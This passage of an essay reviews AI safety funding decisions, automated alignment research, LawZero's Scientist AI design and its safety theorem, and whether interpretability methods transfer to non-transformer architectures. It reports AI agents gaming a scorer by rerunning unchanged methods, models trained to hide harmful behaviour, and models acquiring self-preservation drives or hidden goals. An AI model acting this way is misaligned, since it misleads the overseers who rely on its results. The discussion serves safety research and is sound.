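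In its original thesis, ARIA gave a different reason why very little research went into quantitative guarantees. It wrote that most people thought they were impossible, or too slow and too limited to compete with ordinary AI. If researchers avoid a subject because they think it can't work, a grant for one good demonstration may change their minds, and companies may then carry on without public money. But if they avoid it because the benefits go to others, a demonstration won't be enough, and the government will have to keep paying.

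### Work that is better done later

A programme can fund work that nobody else is doing and still be too early. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes a person who spends ten years on making AI safer. She may find out afterwards that a different part of the problem was more important, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done her work anyway. Starting before she could foresee this was not foolish, but it left her open to bad luck. Ord calls this nearsightedness and thinks it could easily make specific research worth less than a tenth of what the same research would be worth later.

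Ord still gives four reasons to do some things early. Correcting a wrong course helps more the sooner it happens. Skills and better organisation are useful for longer if people acquire them early. Recruiting others or raising money can multiply the effort available later. Finally, some work has serial depth, meaning that each stage must wait for the one before it, so hiring more people can't make up for a late start. Ord is least sure about this last reason because he knows of few examples that need a lead of more than a couple of years.

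The argument mostly favours what ARIA did with Safeguarded AI. The fine-tuning was specific work that better models would make easier, so it could wait. The toolkit involves more steps that must be done in order. The 2025 schedule gave the theorists until September 2026 to deliver a complete language, and the software teams about another year to build it. Engineers and regulators then need time to trust the result, and faster computers will hardly shorten that time.

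Ord wrote when AI researchers' median estimates for human-level AI were 2040 or 2050, and he allowed for 25 to 35 years of waiting. Few people would plan on that much time now. In an addition to the essay, Ord credits the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt with an argument for acting early as a hedge. If the danger arrives soon, few people will have worked on it, so each extra year of work is worth more.

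A rough example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger arrives in two years, when the field will have done 1,000 person-years of work, and a 90% chance that it arrives in ten years, when the total will be 20,000. Suppose also that one more person-year is worth one divided by the total. Work done now helps in both cases, so its expected value is 0.1/1,000 + 0.9/20,000, or 0.000145. Work done in eight years helps only in the second case, so its expected value is 0.9/20,000, or 0.000045. Hedging against the early case therefore makes work now worth about three times as much as later work. Waiting is still better if nearsightedness reduces the value of present work to less than about 31% of the value of later work, and Ord's "less than a tenth" would be well below that.

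So the answer depends heavily on the kind of work and on how soon the danger might come. *Broad Timelines*, a later essay by Ord, argues that nobody has enough evidence to know when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan their combined effort with that uncertainty in mind. Ord's argument leaves out the risk that money a government does not spend this year will go to something else.

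### Automated alignment research

AI models that do safety research could strengthen the case for waiting. In an early attempt, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents study how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* reports that the agents outperformed human researchers.

In a larger experiment in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether agents could find training methods that correct ten known faults, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each fault, four agents surveyed the published research. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a method, described it in a short paper and wrote the code. Once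 a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained a small language model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their scores and tried again.

The researchers scored each test by the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved: (new score − old score)/(perfect score − old score). They combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when results are uneven. A method that achieves 80% of the possible improvement on one test and 20% on another scores 40%, and one that achieves 80% and 0% scores zero. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

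The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 people, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to devise methods for seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the humans.

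The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could try something, see the score and improve it, while the humans had one attempt and never saw a result. The best of about 150 noisy scores will also look somewhat better than it is. The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. Five agents running for two days cost around $960, at about $4 an hour each and excluding the chips used for training, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200.

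In a smaller trial, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model, that had not yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had raised the early version's score on a simulated behaviour audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to guide its search, so part of the gain may be specific to that audit.

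The results have limits that matter for funding decisions. The agents need a test that measures the fault, and no such test exists for faults that nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. A monitor also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. An earlier version of the paper had a less careful title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

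Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had already argued that the hardest part of the field does not work this way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses tasks that have no clear test and on which human judgement is often wrong, such as deciding whether a large body of experiments shows that a new model is safe. An AI system that learns from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice.

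They also worry about evidence that only looks independent. Suppose ten tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If one AI system designed all ten and they share a single blind spot, the chance is one in five. In most sciences, later experiments would expose such an error, but here someone might release the dangerous model first.

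The two papers are compatible. Chen and colleagues cite the institute's argument and say they chose faults with good tests partly because work on those is safer to automate. Together, the papers suggest that a new three-year grant to find training methods against flattery in chatbots would have low additionality, since a company can search for such methods in two days. A grant to discover and measure faults that have no test yet could have much higher additionality, and it would give the automated researchers something to work on.

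The agents also depended on other people's research. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of published work from a run on flattery, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They tried this only once, so the exact size of the drop is unreliable. But the agents mostly chose methods that were already prominent in the literature, and 98% of their attempts on flattery used variations of a single published idea.

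Cheap automated search could also weaken the argument that a change of architecture wastes public money. This argument depends on the assumption that adapting a technique costs about as much as starting again. If agents can fit a training method to a new model in two days, the assumption is wrong for any fault that has a good test. Chen and colleagues worked with models from several developers, but they did not study moving a method from one type of network to another.

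## Scientist AI and the case for funding a different kind of system

An AI company that wants a less flattering chatbot can now search for a training method in two days, but it has much less reason to build a model that never acts. Companies earn money from agents that serve customers or write software, and they train their models to do those jobs well. LawZero wants to build a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no aims of its own. Public money should therefore add more to LawZero's work than it would have to the strand ARIA cancelled, which companies were already making redundant. It is less clear whether LawZero can make its system good enough, or whether anyone will use it.

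### The commitment of September 2026

Canada and Germany announced the funding on 16 September at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montreal. *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, a Polish news report from TVN24, says Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, or more than C$160 million. That adds up to over C$310 million, although LawZero gives the total as "up to" C$300 million. The difference may come from the exchange rate used. At C$1.50 to the euro, roughly the rate at the start of 2025, Germany's share would also be C$150 million, making the total C$300 million.

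LawZero's press release, distributed by PR Newswire (2026), mentions no milestones or conditions for payment. "Up to" normally means some of the money depends on something, perhaps a review or the final cost of the computers, but LawZero does not explain the phrase. Two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C, will provide the dedicated computing facility.

LawZero started with about US$30 million from donors and later won a major grant from the Gates Foundation, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. The new commitment is worth up to about seven times that initial sum. LawZero has said it became a non-profit to be "insulated from market and government pressures", according to BetaKit, which covers Canadian start-ups. That insulation will be harder to maintain now that two governments may provide most of its funding.

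### Telling claims from facts

Language models learn to continue text that people wrote, including text in which people flatter, bargain and scheme. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can pick up human drives such as self-preservation from this training. Later training can make this worse, because it rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them. The model may end up with goals that nobody chose and that its answers do not reveal.

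Scientist AI starts with relabelled data, in which every record must be either a factual observation or a "communication act". Measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as factual. Most text is treated as a communication act, which records only that a certain source said something at a certain time. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards at 9.8 m/s² is recorded as a statement from the society's FAQ in 2025. The system has to estimate separately whether the claim is true.

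It makes the estimate by Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a probability and adjusts it according to how well each possibility explains the evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a mine has closed, and a reporter writes that it has. If she would write this 90% of the time when the mine had closed and 10% of the time when it had not, the probability rises to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

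If the claim comes instead from a rival company that would make it 90% of the time whether or not it was true, the probability stays at 20%. A model that only imitates such articles could learn to write "the mine has closed" in both cases.

The full design applies this reasoning to a vast range of possible explanations of the world, favoring simpler ones. The resulting probabilities are called the Bayesian posterior, and nobody can compute them exactly. LawZero plans to train a neural network, the Predictor, to approximate them. A second component, the Explainer, generates statements that might account for the evidence, such as "the reporter visited the site" or "the rival wants the share price to fall". The Predictor estimates the probability of each statement, and the system can average over several sets of statements before it answers.

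Whenever a source claims X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among its suggestions. The Predictor gets most of its practice with facts from these suggestions, because factual observations are scarce outside science. Bengio and colleagues expect the facts to prevail because they make for short explanations. If a hundred independent witnesses report a flood, one flood explains all the reports, while a hundred separate motives for lying would take much longer to describe.

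However, popular mistakes can also have short explanations. If a hundred websites copied an error from one textbook, the copying would explain their agreement about as briefly as the claim being true. The system would have to notice the copying, and it might not. Bengio and colleagues treat the success of factual explanations as an assumption that needs testing. They also set out requirements for the relabelling but do not supply a finished algorithm that meets them.

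### Rewarding explanation and not effects

An accurate forecaster can still do harm if its developer selects it by results. For example, a developer might build a system that predicts bank failures and keep whichever version is right most often. If depositors read the forecasts, a confident prediction of failure can start a run that makes the bank fail. The selection process then favors versions that cause the failures they predict, even though the developer never asked for this.

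*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio wrote earlier with a different group of colleagues, proposed a training objective that does not depend on interactions with the real world. The 2026 paper turns this into a stricter rule, consequence-invariant training. The developer trains on a fixed set of records and may not reward, rank or select a version of the model, including a saved copy, because of what its answers did or might do after release. If banks fail later, the developer can add those failures as ordinary records to the data for a future training run.

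The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. If q is the probability it publishes for an event y in context x, the forecast is consistent when

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

Here Q is the Predictor's estimate, and the "do" term means that the system publishes q. The estimate must still match q after accounting for the effect of publishing it. If a bank's depositors are nervous, forecasts of 5% and 90% could both meet this condition, because the first would calm depositors and the second would frighten them. Ordinary software around the Predictor then has to choose between the forecasts using criteria that people have written down and audited, such as lower predicted harm.

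The formal version of the rule uses swaps between possible futures. It applies to two futures that share the same past and that the system's starting assumptions treat as equally likely. If swapping them, along with the Predictor's answers about them, never changes how likely a training step is, training cannot favour either one. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that moves left or right along a line and that forecasts can nudge. A predictor that respects the mirror symmetry can't steer the marker to +5 from every side, because it would have to pull equally towards −5. It could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore covers only some targets, and they add that the property is difficult to certify by watching a system's behaviour.

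### What the safety theorem proves

If training reached the exact posterior, the Predictor would have no reporting strategy. Real training stops short of that, and an imperfect Predictor might be wrong in harmful ways. The central theorem of the 2026 paper puts an upper limit on the chance of such harmful errors.

The theorem assumes a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the software uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if the answer is released and if no answer is given. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1−p)), by a set threshold or more. A rise in risk from 1% to 2% is an increase of 0.70, but a rise from 50% to 51% is only 0.04, so the measure reacts strongly when a small risk doubles. The same kind of check can work on an agent's proposed action, which is how Scientist AI could guard other companies' models.

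A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of the harm above a limit that the designers choose. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the exact posterior. They then show that, at any point in training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share in any band. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor after training is at most one in a billion. If C is instead a trillion, the bound is 1 and gives no protection. The proof takes a few lines of averaging over the bands, so the theorem is only as useful as the reasons for thinking R and C are small.

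Bengio and colleagues use the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to suggest why R might be small. Serious harm to 100 users might require the guardrail to miss 100 warning signs for each of them. If each miss had a 1% chance and all were independent, the chance of missing all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the number illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. But a neural network's errors are often related. A Predictor that wrongly believes that people who joke about suicide are safe could miss thousands of warnings for the same reason. If 1% of the Predictors in a band had a misconception like that which was enough to cause the harm, R would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that harmful Predictors can become much more common if the training loss barely penalises the dangerous errors.

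The case for a small C is stronger. Rewarding a model for results in the world creates an incentive to manipulate the world. Consequence-invariant training removes that incentive, so dangerous Predictors can become more common only through accidental links with other things that training rewards.

Measuring either number would be very hard. R refers to random networks that happen to be as accurate as a trained one, and nobody will find one by drawing networks at random. Bengio and colleagues propose that testers search for dangerous Predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but the claim could still be false if testers found none.

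The theorem also measures harm by the exact posterior, not by what would really happen. If the records contain no clue that two medicines interact badly, even a perfect Predictor would miss the danger, and its advice would still count as safe under the theorem. Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose the threshold is just above 0.1 and fifty releases each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.1. If the effects add, the log-odds rise by 5, which raises a risk of one in 10,000 to about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a separate check on the whole deployment. They exclude several dangers from the argument, including deliberate misuse, rigged training data and agents built on top of the Predictor.

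Bengio and colleagues make a detailed case for one way of avoiding hidden goals, and they are candid about its gaps. The paper is still theoretical, and it lists experiments on the relabelling and on the system's caution among the first steps for future work. If those experiments fail, the idea will have been refuted, regardless of which networks other companies are using by then.

### What the bet depends on

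The theory does not depend on the attention mechanism. A Predictor is any function that takes a question and some context and returns a probability. It must be stateless, meaning it carries no memory from one query to the next. A recurrent network qualifies if the developer clears its state after each answer. If the industry moved from transformers to state-space or diffusion models, LawZero could use the new network and keep its objective, but it would have to pay for retraining and gather new evidence about safety, because R depends on how the network starts out and C on how it trains.

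Two other changes, both in training or system design, would cause more trouble. If the best models come to learn continuously from the results of their own actions, LawZero can't copy them without breaking its main rule. If they plan in an abstract space instead of in words, as LeCun hopes, someone will have to translate those plans into statements that are true or false before the Predictor can evaluate them.

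LawZero has also given up the shortcut of fine-tuning existing frontier models, which ARIA's team would have had. Bengio and colleagues write that their Predictor will not start from an ordinary pretrained language model, because the Predictor's data must be relabelled from the beginning. They suggest fine-tuning such a model only as an experiment, to see whether their objective makes it safer and better at reasoning. The finished system could not inherit the abilities of each new open-weight model.

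### Falling behind

When Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025, he told the Guardian that a guardrail needs to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. By that standard, Scientist AI could become obsolete if agents become smarter than it, even if its theory remains correct.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes to a hospital's software, and the guardrail can't assess 200 of them. If its confidence estimates are accurate, it blocks all 200. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take people about 33 hours, and the hospital would probably look for a less cautious product. If the estimates are too high, the guardrail lets the changes through, and one of them may delete patient records. LawZero's design is meant to fail in the first way, which is much safer but could still leave the guardrail without customers.

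Bengio's standard may be too strict for some jobs. Checking something is often easier than producing it, and a guardrail only has to determine whether an action is likely to cause certain harms. The system can also use more computation on a hard case by having the Explainer generate more suggestions. This would add a noticeable expense for a company running millions of agents, because each decision already takes two estimates of harm, and each estimate may be an average over many explanations.

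LawZero's budget is tiny compared with the largest companies' capital spending, and it is also small compared with the cost of training a single frontier model. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that some models then in training cost about $1 billion. That is more than four times LawZero's maximum budget, which also has to pay for researchers and two offices.

Bengio answered in the same Guardian interview that LawZero would first show that the method works, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at full scale. This order is sensible, but it means that complete success with the present money would give Canada and Germany a demonstration, followed by a request for much more. If the demonstration takes four years, the guardrail may be weaker than the agents of that time, but a company could apply the same training method to a larger network. A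 tested method loses less value through delay than a finished model does, as long as it also works at the larger size. The small experiments may not show whether it does, because some problems appear only at scale, as they did with MiniMax's mixed-attention model.

### Can a predictor compete with agents?

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that systems that only give advice will lose to systems that act. One reason is commercial, since a firm that needs a person to approve every trade will be slower than a competitor whose system trades on its own. The other is that an agent can choose what to read, which experiment to run and how long to think, and these choices make it more intelligent. On this view, removing a system's agency also makes it less intelligent.

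Bengio and colleagues answer the objection in an appendix, arguing that a whole system can act even if its Predictor has no goals. Separate software could search databases or run simulations and pass the results to the Predictor. A component that learns which searches to make should be rewarded for improving predictions, not for its effects on the world. For example, a drug researcher could let the software run a simulation and then ask the Predictor how likely the drug is to damage the liver.

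This reply works best where people mainly want an answer. For example, a government adviser who asks whether a vaccine is safe doesn't need the system to take any action. The reply works less well for long tasks such as running a company's computer network, where the system has to try things and learn from the results. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of an agent for such tasks to later work, and their theorem does not cover it.

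DeepSeek's R1 and MiniMax's M2 models support the objection somewhat, because they owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning or to training on agent tasks. LawZero could probably use some of these methods, since rewarding the Explainer for finding correct proofs need not give it any preference about the world. But LawZero can't train the Predictor to get results through its actions, and companies have learned a lot from training models that way. Scientist AI will probably be less capable than an agent trained with the same computing power, at least on tasks that involve acting, though no published comparison shows how much less.

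### Who would use it

The strongest reply to the competition argument is that Scientist AI does not have to replace agents. LawZero expects it to provide guardrails for today's frontier models, so a company could keep its profitable agent and add a separate check. People may need more of these checks as they use more agents. LawZero also hopes that Scientist AI will speed up scientific research, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that it could help people build more advanced AI safely.

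A guardrail still needs buyers, and the largest AI companies can make their own. They know their models better than an outsider, and they can fit a guardrail to each new release before anyone else has access. LawZero's advantage is its independence. A bank that buys an agent may prefer a guardrail from an organisation that does not profit from selling the agent, much as investors want outside auditors. But if the outside guardrail costs more or blocks more useful actions, few companies will choose it without pressure from customers, insurers or the law.

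Scientist AI could therefore end up valid but unused, as some of DARPA's tools may have. ARIA thinks a timely agreement to require such checks is less likely than it once hoped. Canada could try to create demand for them itself. According to TVN24, Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a world institution to oversee AI, independent of the companies, in the same week as the LawZero announcement. Such a body might require an independent guardrail, but it does not exist, and funding LawZero does little to help create it.

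### The sovereignty argument

The ministers justified the money partly on other grounds. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, wants the next generation of AI built "on Canadian terms". Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, mentioned jobs, and Wildberger spoke of technological sovereignty. The funding also follows a broader plan, the Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany, which Canada announced in February to strengthen cooperation on advanced technology among countries that trust one another.

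There is a serious argument for a laboratory in Montreal and Berlin. Canada and Germany depend largely on foreign companies for the most advanced AI. Those companies, or the governments they answer to, can withdraw a model, raise its price or weaken its safeguards. A ministry with no experts of its own may not notice that safeguards have been weakened. The laboratory would give both countries people who know how such systems work. Its systems wouldn't have to match the best American model to be useful in a negotiation or an emergency.

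Whether the money is wasted depends on what the funder wanted. If Scientist AI fails but the governments keep a trained team and a working computing centre, a government that wanted national expertise still has a good part of what it paid for, especially if the researchers stay in the country, whereas a funder who wanted only a guardrail has lost nearly everything. An American company's success also would not make the spending redundant, because it would not give Canada or Germany control over anything.

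However, the argument from national independence supports funding some Canadian or German AI, and only the safety case favors Scientist AI in particular. Canada's 2024 promise of up to C$240 million to Cohere, a Toronto company that builds ordinary language models, also served national independence. That independence is limited, because although the facility will be on Canadian soil, its chips will almost certainly be foreign designs, most likely from Nvidia, which is also one of LawZero's donors.

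Calling the project a national asset, giving it an office in Berlin and putting a computing centre under contract all make it even harder for the two governments to end it quietly. If experiments show that the relabelling doesn't work, the governments could move the computers and most of the staff to another safety problem, but only if the contracts allow it.

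## Whether methods that examine a model's internals transfer to new architectures

If Canada and Germany ever moved LawZero's staff to another safety problem, some of the methods they brought with them would need far more rebuilding than others. The same is true whenever the industry changes the models that researchers study. How much rebuilding a method needs depends mainly on how heavily it relies on the model's internals.

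| Technique | What it requires of the model | What a new architecture can upset |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Inputs and outputs | Almost nothing |
| Preference training | An objective that training can improve | How to calculate the probability of an answer |
| Probes and steering | Access to activations | Where to read or change them |
| Sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis | A known layer structure | The trained analysis tools, and any step that refers to a particular component |
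| Formal verification | Exact mathematical properties of each operation | The proof rules for every new operation |

Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. They change with each input, whereas the parameters stay fixed after training.

In preference training, a person or another model picks the better of two answers, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make that answer more probable. With an ordinary language model, developers can calculate an answer's probability directly by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. They cannot do this with a diffusion model. Preference training still works, but developers have to estimate the probability, which takes some extra mathematics.

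The methods lower in the table can need new code, retraining or new theory when the architecture changes. New code gives researchers access to the relevant internal values of the new model. Retraining is necessary when a method uses a tool trained on one particular model, and new theory is necessary when a method relies on a component or mathematical property that the new model lacks. A programmer can often write the code in days, and a funder can estimate the cost of retraining, but nobody can say in advance how long new theory will take or whether it will work.

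### Probes and steering

Most language models keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, computes something and adds the result back:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the vector that enters layer l, and Fₗ is the computation that layer performs, which usually also uses earlier tokens. The vector has the same form whether Fₗ is attention, a recurrent layer or a set of experts.

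A probe is a small classifier that reads this vector. A researcher might run a model on a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones, record the vector h at one layer, and fit weights w and b so that w·h + b is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The architecture matters only when the researcher decides where to record. The method also relies on an assumption about what the model learned, namely that the concept lies roughly along one direction in the space of these vectors.

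Probes can reveal things that behavioural tests miss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes models that researchers had trained to hide harmful behaviour. Standard tests did not expose this behaviour, but other researchers detected it from the models' activations.

Steering changes a model's activations as well as reading them. Barez and colleagues use the example of a medical chatbot that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then gives in when the patient insists it was only stress. To correct this, researchers write pairs of texts, one that stands by an assessment and one that drops it to please the user. They record the activations for each text at a chosen layer and average the differences between the pairs to get a steering vector v. While the chatbot writes, they replace the activation vector h at that layer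 with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change.

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tests these methods on Mamba, a state-space model, and RWKV, a recurrent network. It compares the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba with BTLM-3b, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text.

To test the probes, they trained both models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and wrongly when it contained "Bob". They fitted probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob, to see whether the correct answer was still readable inside a model that was giving the wrong one. They also built anomaly detectors, which flag a prompt if the probe readings across all layers look unusual. The scores are ROC-AUC, as in TrojAI, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

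| Method | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Probe, difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Probe, linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Anomaly detector, logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Anomaly detector, difference in means | 0.82 | 0.85 |

The probes did slightly better on Mamba than on the transformer, and the anomaly detectors did slightly worse. Scores depended far more on the subject of the questions than on the network. Logistic regression probes scored 0.97 on sentiment and 0.46 on modular addition for Mamba, and 0.96 and 0.55 for the transformer.

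Across seven behaviours, steering had modest effects, changing the probability of the targeted answer by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and it hardly affected flattery in either. A larger RWKV model responded less strongly than Llama 2, a transformer, but more consistently. Paulo and colleagues also steered the recurrent networks through their internal state, which a transformer doesn't have. This worked too, but steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

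Paulo and colleagues had similar success with the tuned lens, which trains a small translator for each layer to turn that layer's intermediate vector into a guess at the next token. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, the guesses improved steadily from layer to layer. Oddly, Mamba's early layers yielded the token the model had just read. They trace this to Mamba's use of the same matrix to convert tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, a choice unrelated to recurrence.

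*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* concludes that the tools it tested "largely work 'out-of-the-box'". Most of the work was writing new code, since fitting a probe or computing a steering vector takes little time on any model. However, the study did not cover circuit analysis, and its largest model had seven billion parameters.

Steering can be unreliable even when the architecture stays the same. Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors often work less well on tasks that differ only slightly from the examples used to create them, and that this can happen without any sign of failure. A vector that stops the medical chatbot from giving in to English speakers might do nothing in Portuguese, and the hospital would get no error message.

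### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these concepts. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f shows how strongly each feature is active, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣfᵢ, which keeps the reconstruction close to the original and most features at zero. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature and give it a label such as "French" or "explosives", often with help from a language model.

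The autoencoder is trained on a layer's vectors without any information about how the layer produced them, so the method suits almost any network with a residual stream and depends less on layer structure than circuit analysis does. The resulting dictionary is specific to one layer of one model, and the same numbers would mean something else in a different network.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, tested whether autoencoders find the same features in different architectures. They trained one autoencoder for each layer of Pythia-160M, a transformer, and of a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. Each autoencoder used 24,576 features to represent vectors of 768 numbers. They ran both models on a million tokens and, for each transformer feature, identified the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with it.

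A correlation below 1 may not be due to the architecture, because autoencoders give somewhat different results each time they are trained. The study therefore included two further comparisons, one with a second set of autoencoders for the same transformer and one with a transformer trained from a different random start.

| What differs from the original features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
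| Only the autoencoder training | 0.81 |
| Also the random start of the transformer | 0.76 |
| Also the architecture | 0.74 |

On average, changing the architecture reduced the correlation by only 0.02 more than a new random start did. The autoencoders' unreliability accounts for a shortfall of 0.19. Individual neurons showed almost no match between the two architectures, so a researcher could not have reused a catalogue of labelled neurons.

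The features that matched best were mostly simple, such as those for a punctuation mark or a word ending. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. That weakens the result for safety research, because a feature for an intention to deceive would presumably be complex. The models were also tiny by current standards.

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (Nagaraj, 2026) used ten times as much text as the earlier comparison, on similarly small models, and again found no systematic difference. Nagaraj reports that 99.98% of Mamba's features scored towards the upper end of his scale of agreement, but calls the support for shared features preliminary. The scale may explain this high figure as much as any similarity between the models does, since the earlier comparison found many loose matches.

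Both studies trained new autoencoders for each model, so they show that the method transfers and that much of what it finds recurs, but not that a dictionary trained on a transformer works on Mamba. In these studies, applying the method to a new architecture mainly required retraining and little new theory.

### Circuit analysis

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out some task inside a network. To find one, researchers often use activation patching, which involves three runs:

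1. In the clean run, the model completes "Michael Jordan professionally played" with "basketball", and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they change the name to Pelé, and the model says "soccer".
3. In the patched run, they repeat the prompt about Pelé but replace one activation with the saved one from the Jordan run.

If "basketball" becomes likely again, the patched activation helped to carry the fact. Researchers measure its effect as the share of the lost probability that the patch recovers:

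(p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

If the probability of "basketball" is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run, the effect is 0.5.

Patching works on any network whose activations a researcher can save and overwrite. The architecture matters when the researcher names the parts to patch and explains what each one does. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) tested how far this kind of analysis transfers, using 2.8-billion-parameter versions of Mamba and Pythia.

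Across 400 facts, two places were important in both the transformer and Mamba: the end of the subject's name in the early and middle layers, and the end of the prompt in the later layers. In the transformer, the non-attention blocks mattered at the end of the subject's name, and attention mattered at the end of the prompt. No component of Mamba specialised in the end of the subject's name. The method and the broad finding therefore transferred, but the division of labour that researchers had described in transformers did not.

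Sharma and colleagues then tried to change facts with ROME, an editing method that treats a parameter matrix as a memory. If the matrix W turns an internal key k for "Emmanuel Macron" into information that leads to "France", ROME adds a small correction Δ so that (W + Δ)k leads to "England" instead, while disturbing other facts as little as possible. In a transformer, the correction goes into one of the non-attention blocks. Mamba has no such blocks, and there was no theory to show where the correction should go instead, so they tried three other matrices in every layer, on 2,000 test facts. All three worked in a range of early and middle layers. The matrix that produces each layer's final output worked best, while the one most similar to the transformer's usual site was unreliable in some middle layers.

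A third method, attention knock-out, failed in its original form. It tests whether a model needs the information that flows from one particular token to another. In a transformer, a researcher sets the attention score for that pair to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero and leaves the other connections open.

Mamba mixes tokens in two stages. A short convolution blends each token with the three before it and passes the result through a nonlinear function, and then the state-space part carries information further along the text. The state-space part is linear, so researchers can calculate what it passed on from one position and subtract it. But the convolution has already spread that token's information over the next three positions, and the nonlinear function combines the tokens' contributions in a way that can't be cleanly separated. If the function were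 squaring, for example, and two tokens contributed 2 and 3, the output would be 25. Separately, the tokens would give 4 and 9, and the remaining 12 can't be assigned to either token alone. When Sharma and colleagues subtracted only the part they could calculate, Mamba could often still use information from the token they had tried to block.

As a substitute, they replaced a token's input to this machinery with an average over 10,000 tokens, which blocks its information from reaching any later position. In early and middle layers, blocking the words that specify the relation, such as "professionally played", lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 50%. This is evidence that information flows similarly in Mamba and transformers, but blocking a token from all later positions can't show what one particular connection does. The main obstacle was theoretical, because nobody had an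 accurate way to define and remove a single token's contribution in Mamba. New code could not solve this, and there was no analysis tool to retrain.

Researchers have had more success with induction circuits, which continue repeated patterns. If a text has contained "Mari Tanaka" and "Mari" appears again, the circuit makes "Tanaka" more likely. In a transformer, one attention head records which word came before each word, and a later head uses that record to find what followed "Mari" last time. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that Mamba does much the same without attention heads. The convolution in layer 17 combines the two words and stores them in the state, one position later than a transformer would. The researchers don't know the reason for the delay. An analyst who knew the algorithm would have had a good idea of what to look for in Mamba, although a search for attention heads would have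 found nothing.

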